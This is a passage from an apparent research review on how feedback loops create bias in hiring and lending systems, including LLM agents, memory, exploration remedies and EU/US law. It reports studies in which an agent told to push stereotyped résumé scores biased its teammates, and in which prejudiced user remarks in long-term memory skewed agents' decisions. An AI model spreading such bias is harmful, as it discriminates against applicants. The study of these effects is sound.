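The researchers invented the villages, so a model cannot have read that their people make good lawyers. As described earlier, the models began with at most small preferences, and the jobs given to each village's people changed a lot from one game to the next. Most of the bias about who does which job must therefore have come from the game.

Training still affects the result in another way. A model has to know that lawyers and bankers are similar before it can apply a success with one to the other. It learns such things about jobs in training, even if it forms its ideas about the villages from its own experience.

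Unlike the invented villages, real groups are already familiar to the models. Wu and colleagues repeated the game with applicants labeled White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, and with jobs stereotypically associated with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again sorted the groups strongly, with scores between 1.21 and 1.52. But the groups' jobs changed much less between games, with scores of 0.14 to 0.30 on a measure that averaged 0.52 for the villages. The same groups mostly got the same jobs each time, which points to inherited bias.

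The 90% success rate would also have given the models little evidence against these stereotypes. If a model gives the first programming job to an Asian applicant because of a stereotype, that person will probably succeed, and the model then has both the stereotype and a good record as reasons to choose an Asian applicant next time. Inherited bias can thus determine who gets the first chance, and the loop can keep anyone else from getting one. The experiment does not separate these two effects, but comparing the models' choices in the first few rounds with those at the end of the game could.

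### Attempts to reduce the sorting

Wu and colleagues tried changing the game, the information about applicants and the instructions.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Every applicant has a 10% chance of success instead of 90% | Less sorting, but only GPT-4o answering directly and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning first scored below random choice |
| Each job has the success rate that GPT-4o expects in the general population, from 6% to 87% | GPT-4o scored 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 when it reasoned first |
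| Refugees' age and education are visible | The index fell by 0.70 on average |
| Refugees' hair color and tattoo shape are visible | The index fell by 0.42 on average |
| The prompt asks for fairness, tells the model that it values equality, or describes a city that values diversity | Some improvement in some models |
| The model earns a bonus for variety | Almost all models scored below random choice, though Gemini stayed biased |

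The first change works because failure leads a model to try other villages. If nine in ten recommendations fail, the first village it tries for legal jobs will probably not build up a good enough record for the model to keep choosing it. In this version, asking models to reason before answering helped some of them a great deal. Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 without reasoning and 0.31 with it.

Extra details about the applicants gave the models other possible explanations for a success. A refugee who settled well in Halifax might have done so because she was young or had a degree. This is encouraging because real applications contain many such details, but the index counted only sorting by ethnic group. A model that wrongly concluded that graduates do better in Halifax would score as fairer, although it had only replaced a false belief about ethnicity with one about education. Education was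 unrelated to ethnicity in the experiment, but the two are often connected in real life, so the new belief could disadvantage the same group by using education as a proxy for ethnicity.

The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Neither this nor the fairness prompts had nearly as much effect as the bonus. The bonus is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of people from that village the model has already recommended for that type of job. The first recommendation earns 1 extra point, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. If everyone has a 90% chance of success, choosing someone from an untried village earns 1.9 points on average, compared with 1.15 for a village with three earlier hires.

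The bonus directly rewards an even spread, so a low score shows that the model followed the incentive, not that it had learned the villages were equally good. When the researchers secretly made each village best at one type of job, the same bonus reduced the number of successful hires.

### When settling early has a cost

In the main game, a model loses nothing by sticking with its first success. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a version in which each village had a 90% success rate in its best type of job and 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. Afterwards they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which village was best at a given job. The models were right 26% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, whether they had played 40 rounds or 80.

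This test is weaker evidence against the agents than it appears, because the differences between villages were too small to detect reliably in so few rounds. A recruiter who divided each type of job equally among the villages and then named the village with the best record would have been right only about 33% of the time after 40 rounds and 39% after 80.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test. In each of 50 rounds, a model passes an arithmetic question to one of two partners and sees whether the answer is right. Partner A is right 60% of the time and partner B 50%. Before each choice, the model sees how often it has used each partner and how well each has done. The researchers ran the test 30 times each with GPT-4, GPT-5 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

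All three models tended to settle on one partner within the first few rounds and use it for almost all the rest. That partner was often B, which would give about 25 right answers over a full run, compared with 30 for A. Fifty rounds are too few to be sure which partner is better, since that would take nearly 400 questions to each, but the models' mistake was to stop comparing the partners while they still knew so little. A standard exploration method, which favors partners with few trials, used A much more consistently.

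Telling the models to explore did not reliably help. In larger tests, where several agents consulted one another on benchmark questions, agents told to balance new partners against proven ones often did worse than agents that picked partners at random. Choi and colleagues found that an explicit exploration rule for choosing partners worked better than a general instruction, as the variety bonus had.

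### Reputations among numbered workers

An individual can also gain a false reputation. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, simulated workplaces in which the workers were language-model agents identified by numbers instead of names. The workers repeatedly received tasks from jobs such as data scientist, manager or janitor, and each had an 80% chance of success whatever the task. The system announced the results, and the workers talked to one another. At the end, they rated which jobs suited which colleagues. In some runs, all tasks were assigned at random. In others, a supervisor agent that could read the whole history took over the assignments.

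The researchers' role stereotyping index is the share of a worker's ratings that falls in the most common job category, multiplied by the natural logarithm of the number of categories. With four categories, it ranges from 0.35, if colleagues think a worker is equally suited to all of them, to 1.39, if they think the worker is suited to only one. The index averaged about 0.7 (a share of about 51%) with random assignment and 0.9 (about 65%) with a supervisor.

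Within a single run, some workers became closely linked to particular jobs, with scores of 0.8 to 1.0 out of a maximum of 1. Averaged over all runs, however, the links were nearly uniform, so the reputations must have formed separately in each workplace. When the researchers replaced the workers' numbers with descriptions of age, sex and appearance, the averages were no longer uniform and ranged from 0.06 to 0.52. One man with glasses, for example, often seemed suited to data science. Those differences came from the models' training.

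The supervisor creates a feedback loop, because its opinion of a worker determines which tasks that worker gets a chance to do well. The random condition has no such loop, but its score of 0.7 is hard to interpret. A worker who happens to draw three cleaning tasks will have a record in cleaning, so colleagues may just be describing that record. Guo and Xu have no equivalent of the hiring game's random-choice score to show how much sorting to expect from luck alone.

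The difference between 0.7 and 0.9 is better evidence, but the supervisor took over only after a phase of random assignment, so the longer shared history may explain part of the increase. A language model also searched the records of each run for stereotypes, but it found them in 98–100% of runs for every family of models, with or without a supervisor, so this second measure does not help with the comparison.

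The study concerns individuals, not groups. If everyone thinks of worker 7 as a janitor, only worker 7 has an undeserved reputation. The experiment did not test whether the supervisor would also begin giving cleaning tasks to workers who resembled worker 7, which would create a disparity between groups.

### When agents share their experience

Companies may connect their agents so that each can learn from the others' results. Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, tested how this affects a hiring market. Ten GPT-4o agents each hired from ten equally productive groups over 200 rounds. In one condition, each agent saw only its own results, while in the second it also saw the other nine agents' choices and results.

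With separate records, each group received between 5% and 15% of all hires. With shared records, about 80% of hires came from a single group, leaving the other nine groups with about 2% each. When one group gained a small early lead, all ten agents saw it at the same time and hired more from that group. Human players did the same to a lesser extent. In more than 78% of the connected human markets, one group received over half of the hires in the final round.

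The isolated agents in the first condition may each have been biased despite the even totals. If each had a different favorite, their biases would cancel out across the market. Applicants would still be better off than if all the employers made the same mistake, as in the earlier example of lenders that refuse the same people.

Sharing also helped GPT-4o agents when one group really was more productive. Connected agents identified that group faster and made 4.75% more successful hires than isolated ones. A company deciding whether to connect its agents cannot know in advance whether one group is more productive. Gao and Bai also found that more exploratory strategies and more optimistic starting beliefs reduced the inequality without removing it.

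Agents that discuss the same candidate can also pass on a bias. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied teams of four agents that scored résumés for different qualities, such as experience and subject knowledge, and read one another's comments between rounds. The 8,000 invented résumés were 200 originals, each in 40 versions that implied different genders and ethnicities. The researchers instructed one agent to push its scores toward stereotypes.

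The other agents' scores became biased too, and they stayed biased after the researchers removed the first agent. Teams that combined models from different developers were not noticeably better protected. An employer that discovered a faulty agent would therefore need to switch it off, discard the discussion and have the remaining agents start again. However, Ganesh and colleagues introduced the bias on purpose, and the agents never learned how any candidate performed, so their study is evidence that bias persists rather than that it arises from experience.

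### Prejudice that enters through memory

In the hiring game, a model's experience ends with the conversation, but agents with long-term memory can carry their experience into later tasks. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with three widely used memory systems (Mem0, LangMem and Letta) over 100 exchanges with a simulated user.

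The user asked ordinary exam questions. In some runs, another model rewrote 10%, 20% or 30% of them to include a prejudiced remark, such as blaming a personal setback on some group. The question itself stayed the same, and the agent stored the whole exchange. After every 20 exchanges, the researchers asked the agent to make decisions about people, such as predicting a salary or judging whether someone would repay a loan. The descriptions of these people differed only in a trait such as race, age or religion.

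The researchers measured disparity as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, if two groups average 60 and 50, the disparity is 5. The table shows how much disparity rose over 80 exchanges when 30% of the messages contained prejudice, and the effect of a remedy called dynamic memory tagging.

| Model and memory system | No remedy | Tags from a small model | Tags from a large model |
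|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with Mem0 | +5.65 | +6.25 | +2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with LangMem | +2.31 | +1.85 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with Letta | +1.72 | +1.75 | +0.98 |
| Claude Haiku 3 with Mem0 | +0.72 | +0.50 | +0.35 |
| Claude Haiku 3 with LangMem | +2.43 | +2.55 | +1.10 |
| Claude Haiku 3 with Letta | +0.23 | +0.21 | +0.12 |

For a trait with only two groups, a rise of 5.65 would widen the gap between their average scores by 11.3 points. The choice of memory system mattered as much as the choice of model. The commercial models GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash stayed fairly stable even with many prejudiced messages. The small open model Llama-3.2-3B did too, perhaps because it makes less use of what it reads. That would fit the finding that larger models sort the invented villages more.

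Prejudice about one trait often affected decisions about others. When the user's remarks concerned only one trait, disparities for the other traits rose in 70% of the combinations tested. Random variation alone would produce a rise in about half of them, so this result is less dramatic than it seems. For example, remarks that poor people are unreliable were often followed by lower scores for racial minorities. Remarks about age, however, often reduced the other disparities.

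The experiment shows that prejudice can build up in an agent's memory and influence its later choices about people. It does not show that the agents learned from their own decisions, because the prejudice came from the user's messages, and the agents never stored the test decisions or found out how they turned out.

The remedy uses a second model, which has no memory, to inspect the stored material. If it detects possible prejudice, it adds a label giving the type and direction, such as a preference for young people. The deciding model can then treat the remark as someone's opinion. Using DeepSeek-V3.1 as the second model reduced the rise in disparity by 43–55%. The small Llama model did poorly in this role and sometimes made things worse. A fixed instruction to stay neutral and ignore biased history helped much less than good labels.

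Tagging would probably do little about bias generated by the feedback loop. The note "recommended a Tufa as a lawyer, good fit" is true and contains no prejudice, so an inspector would have nothing to label. The problem is that notes about everyone else are missing, so an inspector would also have to count how often the agent had tried each group.

Agents can also overgeneralize from experience. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) found that recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote overly broad notes after harmless tasks and later followed them. For instance, if a user tells an agent not to ask for confirmation during a minor clean-up, the agent might record that this user never wants to confirm anything. In most comparisons, such notes did more harm than a full transcript of the same conversation. A hiring agent could similarly turn one disappointing hire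 into a rule about a kind of applicant, but the study did not involve social groups.

Not every bias spreads through memory. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) found that a preference for long answers passed through stored examples to later agents running on an older DeepSeek model, but not to agents running on two newer models. A preference for citing authorities did not spread in any of the controlled tests. Even without long-term memory, an agent's recent verdicts can affect its next one. Temkit found that 11 models leaned slightly toward whichever verdict had been more common earlier in the conversation. The effect was about twice as large for cases on which the models had been unsure, and it did not grow as the conversation got longer. A borderline applicant might therefore be slightly less likely to be approved after a run of refusals.

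### How close these experiments come to deployed agents

The experiments test different parts of a deployed system.

| Experiment | Does the system learn from its own choices? | What does it remember? | Whom does it judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | The current conversation | Mostly invented groups, with few other details |
| Choi and colleagues | Yes | A running count of results | Two partner agents |
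| Guo and Xu | Only with a supervisor | All earlier tasks and messages | Numbered agents |
| Gao and Bai | Yes | Summaries of results | Invented groups |
| Ma and colleagues | No | Long-term memory | Descriptions of people from real groups |
| Ganesh and colleagues | No | The team's discussion | Realistic résumés |

None of these studies combines long-term memory, realistic applicants and learning from the agent's own choices. A deployed hiring or lending agent would need all three to develop this kind of bias about real applicants over months of use.

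The hiring game's 90% success rate is high for a difficult job but realistic for loans, since most approved borrowers repay. A lending agent would therefore see mostly successes among the people it approved and have little reason to try other applicants. The models sorted most under these conditions.

Other features of the game probably exaggerate the effect. Applicants compete less directly for loans than for jobs. Real applications also give an agent more information than the name of a village. When models in the refugee experiment could see age and education, most came close to random choice, although Gemini and Claude still scored around 0.7.

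Delayed feedback could make bias either weaker or stronger. In the game, the agent sees each result before making its next choice, so a single success can influence every later choice. An employer using an agent might fill 100 jobs before learning how the first person performed. If the agent spread those jobs over several groups, it would start learning from many results at once, and luck would matter less. But it would have made all 100 choices without any experience, so any inherited preference would determine whose results it saw.

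A developer could study this fairly cheaply by running the balanced, repeated test described earlier on an agent that starts with an empty long-term memory. The agent would read realistic invented résumés, choose people, and, after a delay, learn the results only for those it chose.

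## What interrupts the loop, and at what cost?

The lender in the earlier examples refuses everyone in neighborhood P based on ten old loans, so it gets no new repayment records there. It could lend to some of the people it now refuses, or guess how they would have repaid. It could also train its model to meet a fairness target, or let staff overrule the model. All four options work better with at least a few real outcomes from people the lender would normally refuse, but getting those outcomes costs money and can harm borrowers.

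### Approving some applicants at random

In the simplest form of exploration, a lender keeps its cut-off but approves a random share of the people just below it. With a cut-off of 80%, it might approve one in five applicants whose predicted chance of repaying is between 70% and 80%. These loans are the cheapest to experiment with because the lender expects to lose little on each. Because the lender picks the borrowers at random, they are a representative sample of the applicants in that range.

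But the experiment never reaches people further down. If only five of P's ten trial borrowers had repaid, the lender would predict a 50% chance for everyone in P, and nobody there would qualify.

Retraining alone may never fix a model that wrongly refuses people. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, consider a lender whose cut-off is stricter than the most profitable one. Some learning methods change a model only when it makes mistakes on its training data. If the lender uses one and everyone it approves repays, as predicted, the model has made no mistakes, so the next one refuses the same people. If each update has at most a 1% chance of approving anyone the previous model refused, their proof implies at least a 90% chance that the lender's rule is still wrong after ten updates.

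The proof does not cover a model that accepts new applicants by extrapolating from those already accepted, as a credit model might after wealthy borrowers in P repay. But extrapolation can also fail. Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a new bank that breaks even when borrowers repay 70% of its loans. The bank first lent only to people above a certain credit score, then used their repayments to build a model for everyone. If the starting score was 650 or more, the model's decisions were essentially useless, no matter how many loans the bank had observed. An audit of approval rates would have missed the problem, because the rates for Black and white applicants were almost equal.

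The researchers' remedy is to give every kind of applicant some chance of approval. In the version best suited to lending, the bank approves everyone above the cut-off and approves people below it with probability

1/(1 + e^(−s)),

where s is the applicant's score from the model, which is zero at the cut-off and negative below it. Someone just below the cut-off has almost a 50% chance, someone at −2 has a 12% chance, and someone at −4 has a 2% chance. When the bank retrains, it uses inverse propensity weighting, as Li and colleagues did for hiring, so a borrower who had a 2% chance of approval counts as 50 people.

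Kilbertus and colleagues also tested exploration on Florida records of whether people were rearrested, where the decision was whether to release someone from custody. A fixed cut-off did slightly better at first. After about 100 of the 200 rounds, the exploring rules had overtaken it, even counting their early losses, and their release rates differed less between white people and others than the cut-off's did. The researchers had to treat the records as complete, although outcomes were probably missing from them as well.

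### Limiting the number of bad loans

A lender may be unwilling to accept heavy losses in the early rounds. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, therefore limit the share of approved loans that may go bad. The lender uses its model for the kinds of applicant it has observed often enough. It approves a limited number of other applicants at random, and can give better odds to people who look promising or whose group it has seldom accepted. Once it has seen enough outcomes for a kind of applicant, it starts using the model for them too.

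The number of trial loans it can make is

n × (α − α₀)/(1 − α),

where n is the number of familiar applicants it approves, α₀ is the share of them who may default, and α is the overall limit. Our lender makes 2,000 loans a year in neighborhood Q, and 15% of those borrowers default. If it sets an overall limit of 17%, it can make 2,000 × 0.02/0.83, or 48, trial loans a year in P. Even if all 48 borrowers defaulted, it would have 348 bad loans out of 2,048, just under 17%.

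Keswani and colleagues tested the method on data about roughly 251,000 Californians, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for repayment. They deliberately made the starting records unrepresentative. The simulated lender earned 200 for each good applicant it approved and lost 500 for each bad one.

| Method | Average revenue per round | Racial gap in approvals of good applicants |
|---|---|---|
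| Exploration with a limit and fairness rules | 74,100 | 6 points |
| Retraining on accepted applicants, with a fairness rule | 71,100 | 11 points |
| The method of Kilbertus and colleagues | 44,900 | 9 points |
| An ideal model trained on a fair sample of everyone | 75,700 | 12 points |

Revenue varied so much between repetitions that the small advantage over ordinary retraining could be due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that exploration cost very little here. In a smaller test on German credit data, the method of Kilbertus and colleagues earned slightly more than the limited version, but 24% of its approvals were bad, compared with 11% of the limited version's.

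In these tests, every outcome arrived before the next round, whereas a real lender waits months or years for outcomes. The guarantee that the lender stays within its limit also requires more applicants per round than there are distinct kinds of applicant. A lender with dozens of variables would have to group similar applicants to come close to meeting that requirement.

### What a trial loan costs

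Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $200 and a default costs it $800, so the lender breaks even at the 80% cut-off. If people in P repay 70% of their loans, as the lender believes, each trial loan to them loses $100 on average. If they repay 85%, each one earns $50 on average.

The lender makes 100 trial loans in P. If at least 80 borrowers repay, it lends to all 200 applicants each year for the next five years.

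| | If P repays 70% | If P repays 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the trial | −$10,000 | +$5,000 |
| Chance that the lender continues | 2% | 93% |
| Result of five more years, if it continues | −$100,000 | +$50,000 |
| Average total | −$11,600 | +$51,700 |

The trial is worth making if the lender thinks there is more than about an 18% chance that P's repayment rate is 85%. Suppose the lender considered rates of 70% and 85% equally likely before lending in P. Three defaults in ten loans are about twice as likely at 70% as at 85%, so the lender should still give 85% about a one-in-three chance. The trial would then earn the lender about $9,000 on average, even though its records predict a loss on every loan.

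This calculation depends on the size of the neighborhood. If P had only 20 applicants a year, 100 trial loans would take five years, and another five years of lending would earn at most $5,000. The lender would need to be about 50% sure of the higher rate for the trial to be worthwhile. A smaller trial would cost less but be wrong more often. A lender that cares only about profit therefore has the least reason to test the smallest groups, which are also the most likely to lose out through bad luck.

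Approving loan applicants at random can be expensive. The microlender studied by Kozodoi and colleagues did this for 1,967 applicants in Spain, and 66% of them fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of its ordinary borrowers. That is about 530 more people in serious arrears than the same number of ordinary loans would have produced. The lender drew its sample from all applicants, so a trial limited to people near the cut-off should cost less per loan.

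### Who bears the cost

A lender can spread its losses over thousands of other loans, but a borrower who defaults is left with the debt and a damaged credit record. In the earlier invented example, repaying a loan added 50 points to a credit score and defaulting subtracted 100. If 70% of the trial borrowers in P repaid, their average score would rise by 5 points, but 30 of every 100 would lose 100 points each. For those who had already missed payments, the lower score could make further defaults more likely.

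When the lender makes the trial loans, it does not know P's true repayment rate. If the rate is 85%, the trial borrowers face the same risk as borrowers in Q, and it is hard to argue that the lender has treated them worse. If the rate is 70%, the lender has exposed them to a higher risk, partly for its own benefit and that of future applicants.

Refusing everyone also harms applicants who would have repaid. If 85% of P's applicants would repay, the lender turns away 170 good borrowers a year. At one bank, business owners just above the cut-off for a loan later earned over 10% more than those just below it.

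The lender could reduce the harm by making smaller loans or charging trial borrowers less. But people may repay a small or cheap loan more readily than an ordinary one, so the trial would no longer measure how likely they are to repay an ordinary loan. Forgiving some of the debt after a default would avoid this problem, as long as borrowers did not expect it. A government could also pay for the trial, similar to the hiring subsidy Komiyama and Noda propose.

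In criminal justice, an experiment can harm people outside it, because someone a judge releases to gain information may commit another crime. Kilbertus and colleagues consider it unethical to release defendants by a coin flip and call for research on how to explore ethically in different fields.

### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

A lender can avoid trial loans by estimating the missing outcomes. The method of Kozodoi and colleagues adds only some refused applicants to the training data:

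1. A program compares refused applicants with accepted ones. The lender drops those who are most different, because it cannot judge them reliably, and those who are most similar, because they would teach it little.
2. A simple model, trained on accepted applicants, scores a random sample of the rest. The lender labels only the most extreme cases, and it labels more people as defaulters than as repayers because refused applicants are riskier on average.
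3. A more powerful model learns from the accepted applicants and the newly labelled ones together.
4. The lender repeats the labelling and training until the model stops improving.

To judge whether a new model is an improvement, the lender needs a test that includes refused applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues draw a random outcome for each refused applicant, based on an earlier model's prediction, and average the results over many draws. In a simulation where 21% of approved loans went bad, testing on accepted borrowers alone gave an estimate of about 1%. The corrected test reduced the typical error from 20 percentage points to 9.

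The labelling method itself helped less. In the simulation, the share of approved loans that went bad was 6 percentage points higher when the model learned only from accepted applicants than when it learned from every applicant's outcome. The method removed about a quarter of that difference, and it was useful mainly when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants. On the Spanish loans, it lowered the share of bad loans from 23.9% to 22.1%. Labelling every refused applicant as a defaulter, which is simple and which some lenders do, raised the share to 31.4%.

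The estimates can be wrong if refused applicants differ from accepted ones in ways the data do not record. Suppose loan officers turn away people with unstable jobs but do not record the reason. Refused applicants will then default more often than accepted ones with the same income and credit score, and a model trained on accepted borrowers will underestimate their risk. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated this by hiding one of three traits from the model and overriding some decisions based on that trait. Their method still did better than ignoring refused applicants. When overrides exceeded 20% of decisions, however, it did worse than an older technique that estimates how the lender selects borrowers as well as how they repay. A lender usually cannot tell from its data how serious this problem is.

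The method would not help P either. The lender would probably drop applicants from P as too unfamiliar, or label many of them as defaulters because its model already underestimates how likely they are to repay. The study measured accuracy and profit, not gaps between groups.

Valdrighi and colleagues designed a method for training lending models when the lender keeps a fixed cut-off. It calculates a range of possible repayment rates for each refused applicant, based on the most similar people the lender has ever accepted. Suppose borrowers with a credit score of 600 repay 85% of loans, and the rate can change by at most 2 percentage points for every 10 points of score. Someone with a score of 550 must then have a rate between 75% and 95%. The lender trains its model to perform well even if the least favorable rate in that range is correct.

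In a simulated lending market, this method came closer than competing methods to a model with access to every outcome. Reusing accepted applicants from earlier rounds made almost no difference on its own. But the method requires an estimate of how quickly repayment rates can change between similar applicants, which lenders cannot get from accepted cases alone. The researchers estimated it from a small set of randomly accepted applicants, so the lender still needs some exploration.

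### Fairness targets that account for missing outcomes

A lender can also train its model to give up some profit to narrow a gap between groups. But if the lender measures the gap only among accepted people, the fairness target may have no effect. Equality of opportunity, for instance, always appears to be met among accepted people, so the penalty for unfairness is always zero and the model maximizes profit.

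Valdrighi and colleagues developed an algorithm called SELLF to solve this problem. It uses reinforcement learning to improve its decisions by trial and error in a simulated market. It gives each applicant a probability of approval and receives a reward for profit, minus two penalties.

One of SELLF's two penalties depends on the gap between groups after a second model has filled in the missing outcomes. If the permitted gap is 5 percentage points, the penalty begins at 2.5 to leave room for errors in the estimates. The other penalty applies when refused applicants differ too much from the people SELLF has previously accepted. For example, if one kind of applicant makes up 20% of refusals but only 2% of past approvals, each accepted person has to represent ten refused ones. The penalty grows with the square of that number, which strongly favors approving a few people of every kind.

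In the simulated lending market, a borrower's credit score rises after a repayment and falls after a default. The profits in the table exclude the lender's starting balance of 1,000.

| Method | True gap in approvals of good borrowers | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit only | 38 points | 625 |
| Best of three fairness methods that check accepted people only | 30 points | 630 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 246 |
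| SELLF, but refusing anyone with less than a 25% chance of approval | 5 points | 326 |
| A fairness method that can see every outcome | 5 points | 157 |

SELLF nearly eliminated the gap but reduced profit by about 60%. The version that refused the riskiest applicants outright reduced profit by about half. SELLF earned more than the method with access to every outcome because it approved more people.

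SELLF worked less well in other simulations. In a simulation of bail decisions, it reduced the gap in correct decisions between Black and white defendants from 9 points to 5. In a simulation of school admissions, it reduced the gap in exam success only from 15 points to 12, and no method reached the target of 5. Students' starting positions largely determined who passed, and admission decisions could change that only slowly.

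The main obstacle to using SELLF is its training, which took 500,000 steps in each simulation. No lender could make experimental loans on that scale, and Valdrighi and colleagues say a version that learns from historical records is still needed. A lender could train SELLF in a simulation of its own market, but the result would depend on the simulation's assumptions about how loans affect borrowers. SELLF also uses group membership to make decisions, and many lenders do not have that information.

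### When staff can overrule the model

Human review can preserve a model's mistakes as well as catch them. Bauer, Heigl and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops in Machine Learning*, simulated repeated decisions similar to loan approvals. Updating the model on its own results reduced discrimination and made the decisions more efficient over time. But people with the power to override the model could prevent the updates from correcting it, and could even make an initially fair model discriminatory.

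*The Terminator of Social Welfare?*, a working paper by an overlapping team (Bauer, Pfeuffer and colleagues), explains how researchers can observe outcomes that a lender would miss. Participants played a game in pairs, each starting with 10 units of money. The first player decides whether to send the 10 units to the second, who then decides whether to send 10 units back. Any money sent doubles on the way. If both send, each ends up with 20. If only the first sends, the first ends up with nothing. Sending money resembles making a loan, and returning it resembles repayment.

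Participants in the second role stated in advance whether they would repay money sent to them, so the researchers knew who would have repaid even when the first player sent nothing. The researchers trained several models to make the first player's decision, using unrepresentative data to bias some of them against women. More biased models produced worse results, and even men did better under an unbiased model. Yet all the models seemed equally accurate when the researchers looked only at cases in which the model had sent money. Retraining partly corrected the bias, presumably because even the biased models sent money to some women.

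An override can stop this correction by removing the outcomes the model would learn from. Suppose our lender's model starts approving 50 people a year in P, but loan officers refuse 45 of them. The lender would then need 20 years, instead of two, to collect 100 new repayment records there.

A fair model can go wrong for the same reason. If officers turn away most applicants from one group, the model has few cases from that group to learn from, and a chance run of bad outcomes can then lead to the group's continued exclusion, as happened in P.

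Overrides can help when an officer approves someone the model refused, because the lender then learns whether that person repays. But officers may choose these borrowers for reasons that the data do not record, so they may not represent other refused applicants. A lender could learn more by letting the model's approvals stand in a random share of the cases that officers want to refuse, then comparing the repayments with what the officers expected.

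*Algorithmic Discrimination*, a project page from the Frankfurt financial research institute SAFE, recommends safeguards to ensure that human decision-makers do not continue discriminatory patterns when a model keeps learning. The underlying research shows that human overrides can continue these patterns, but not how often this happens with real loan officers. The research also relied on a game lasting a few minutes, which leaves out much of what affects repayment over several years.

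### Matching the remedy to the loop

Random approval supplies missing outcomes, but some loops continue even when a lender sees every outcome.

| What the lender's decisions change | What could interrupt the loop | What would miss the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcomes it sees | Random approval, or estimates if refused applicants resemble accepted ones | A fairness target measured only on accepted people |
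| Whether borrowers repay, because risky-looking ones pay more | Standard terms for a random sample of borrowers | Random approval at the higher interest rate |
| Who applies | Inviting people who have stopped applying | Random approval of those who still apply |
| What people's records show | Small first loans, or other records such as rent payments | Retraining on the same thin records |
| People's real circumstances | Lending that improves borrowers' prospects, with a long-term target such as SELLF's | More accurate prediction of who will repay |

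The simulations in this section mainly test remedies for missing outcomes, though SELLF's lending market also includes changes in credit scores. The other pairings follow from how each loop works and need testing with real applicants.

Other systems need different versions of these remedies. A police department can give less weight to crimes that officers find in heavily patrolled areas. For a language-model agent, a bonus for trying different groups works like exploration. Labeling prejudiced notes in the agent's memory mainly addresses bias that others introduced.

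A lender may also need to combine remedies in the right order. If many people in P have stopped applying and those who still apply face higher interest rates, the lender first has to attract new applicants, then approve a random sample of them on the same terms as borrowers in Q.

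## What does the law require of those who run such systems?

The lender had a neutral rule and a fair sample when it made its ten trial loans in neighborhood P. The harm to protected group G began later, when the lender stopped lending there and so stopped learning. If the law required a check only before launch, that check would not detect this harm. A European Union law explicitly mentions feedback loops, but as of December 2026 lenders and employers do not yet have to follow that part of it. In the United States, the legal theory that best fits the problem still covers hiring and home loans, but a federal agency now denies that it applies under the main law on credit discrimination.

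### The EU's clause on feedback loops

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of them, including software that evaluates people's creditworthiness (except to detect fraud) and software that recruits people or filters job applications. A listed system is exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow preparatory task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, such as credit scoring software.

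Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go into service to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. Article 10 also requires them to examine training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, and to identify gaps in the data. The missing repayment records from P are a gap of this kind.

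The scope of Article 15(4) is unclear. A system that adjusts itself after every case plainly continues to learn, but a bank that retrains once a year could argue that each version stays fixed while in use. With a language-model agent, the model may never change while its memory grows. The clause refers to systems rather than models, so the memory probably counts. A refusal in P also affects later data by omission, which is a less obvious case of an output influencing an input. The phrase "as far as possible" does not specify how large a gap a lender may leave or how many trial loans it must make.

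Other articles require providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed, to monitor its performance after launch and throughout its life. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a learning system do not count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. A lender that documented its yearly retraining in advance might therefore never have to repeat the assessment. Providers of credit and hiring systems do the assessment themselves.

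These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed them shortly before that date. The new date for systems in Annex III is December 2, 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Under the transitional rules in the 2024 text, systems already in service when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If ordinary retraining does not count as a change in design, an old credit model could keep learning from its own decisions for years without having to meet these duties.

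Until then, Europeans have to rely mainly on older law. In 2018, Zuiderveen Borgesius identified non-discrimination law and data protection law as the most relevant tools. EU non-discrimination law covers indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Because indirect discrimination is defined by a rule's effects, the law applies whether the bias was present at launch or developed later.

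But most such laws protect only people who share a listed trait. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that AI can sort people into new groups that do not correlate with any listed trait, and a loop can create such a group by chance. If P had the same mix of people as the rest of the city, its 200 applicants a year would face the same unfair refusals but probably have no discrimination claim. Even people with a good claim may not know it, since they can't see why the system refused them.

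### Two kinds of discrimination in US law

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended the harm.

| What the lender does | Disparate treatment? | Disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts points from every applicant in G | Yes | Also likely |
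| Refuses P because most applicants there belong to G | Yes, because it uses neighborhood to target the group | Also likely |
| Refuses P because only seven of ten borrowers repaid | Not without evidence of intent | Possibly, since it approves 74% of G and 96% of everyone else |
| Approves extra applicants because they belong to G, to learn how they repay | Yes, against the applicants it passes over | Unlikely |

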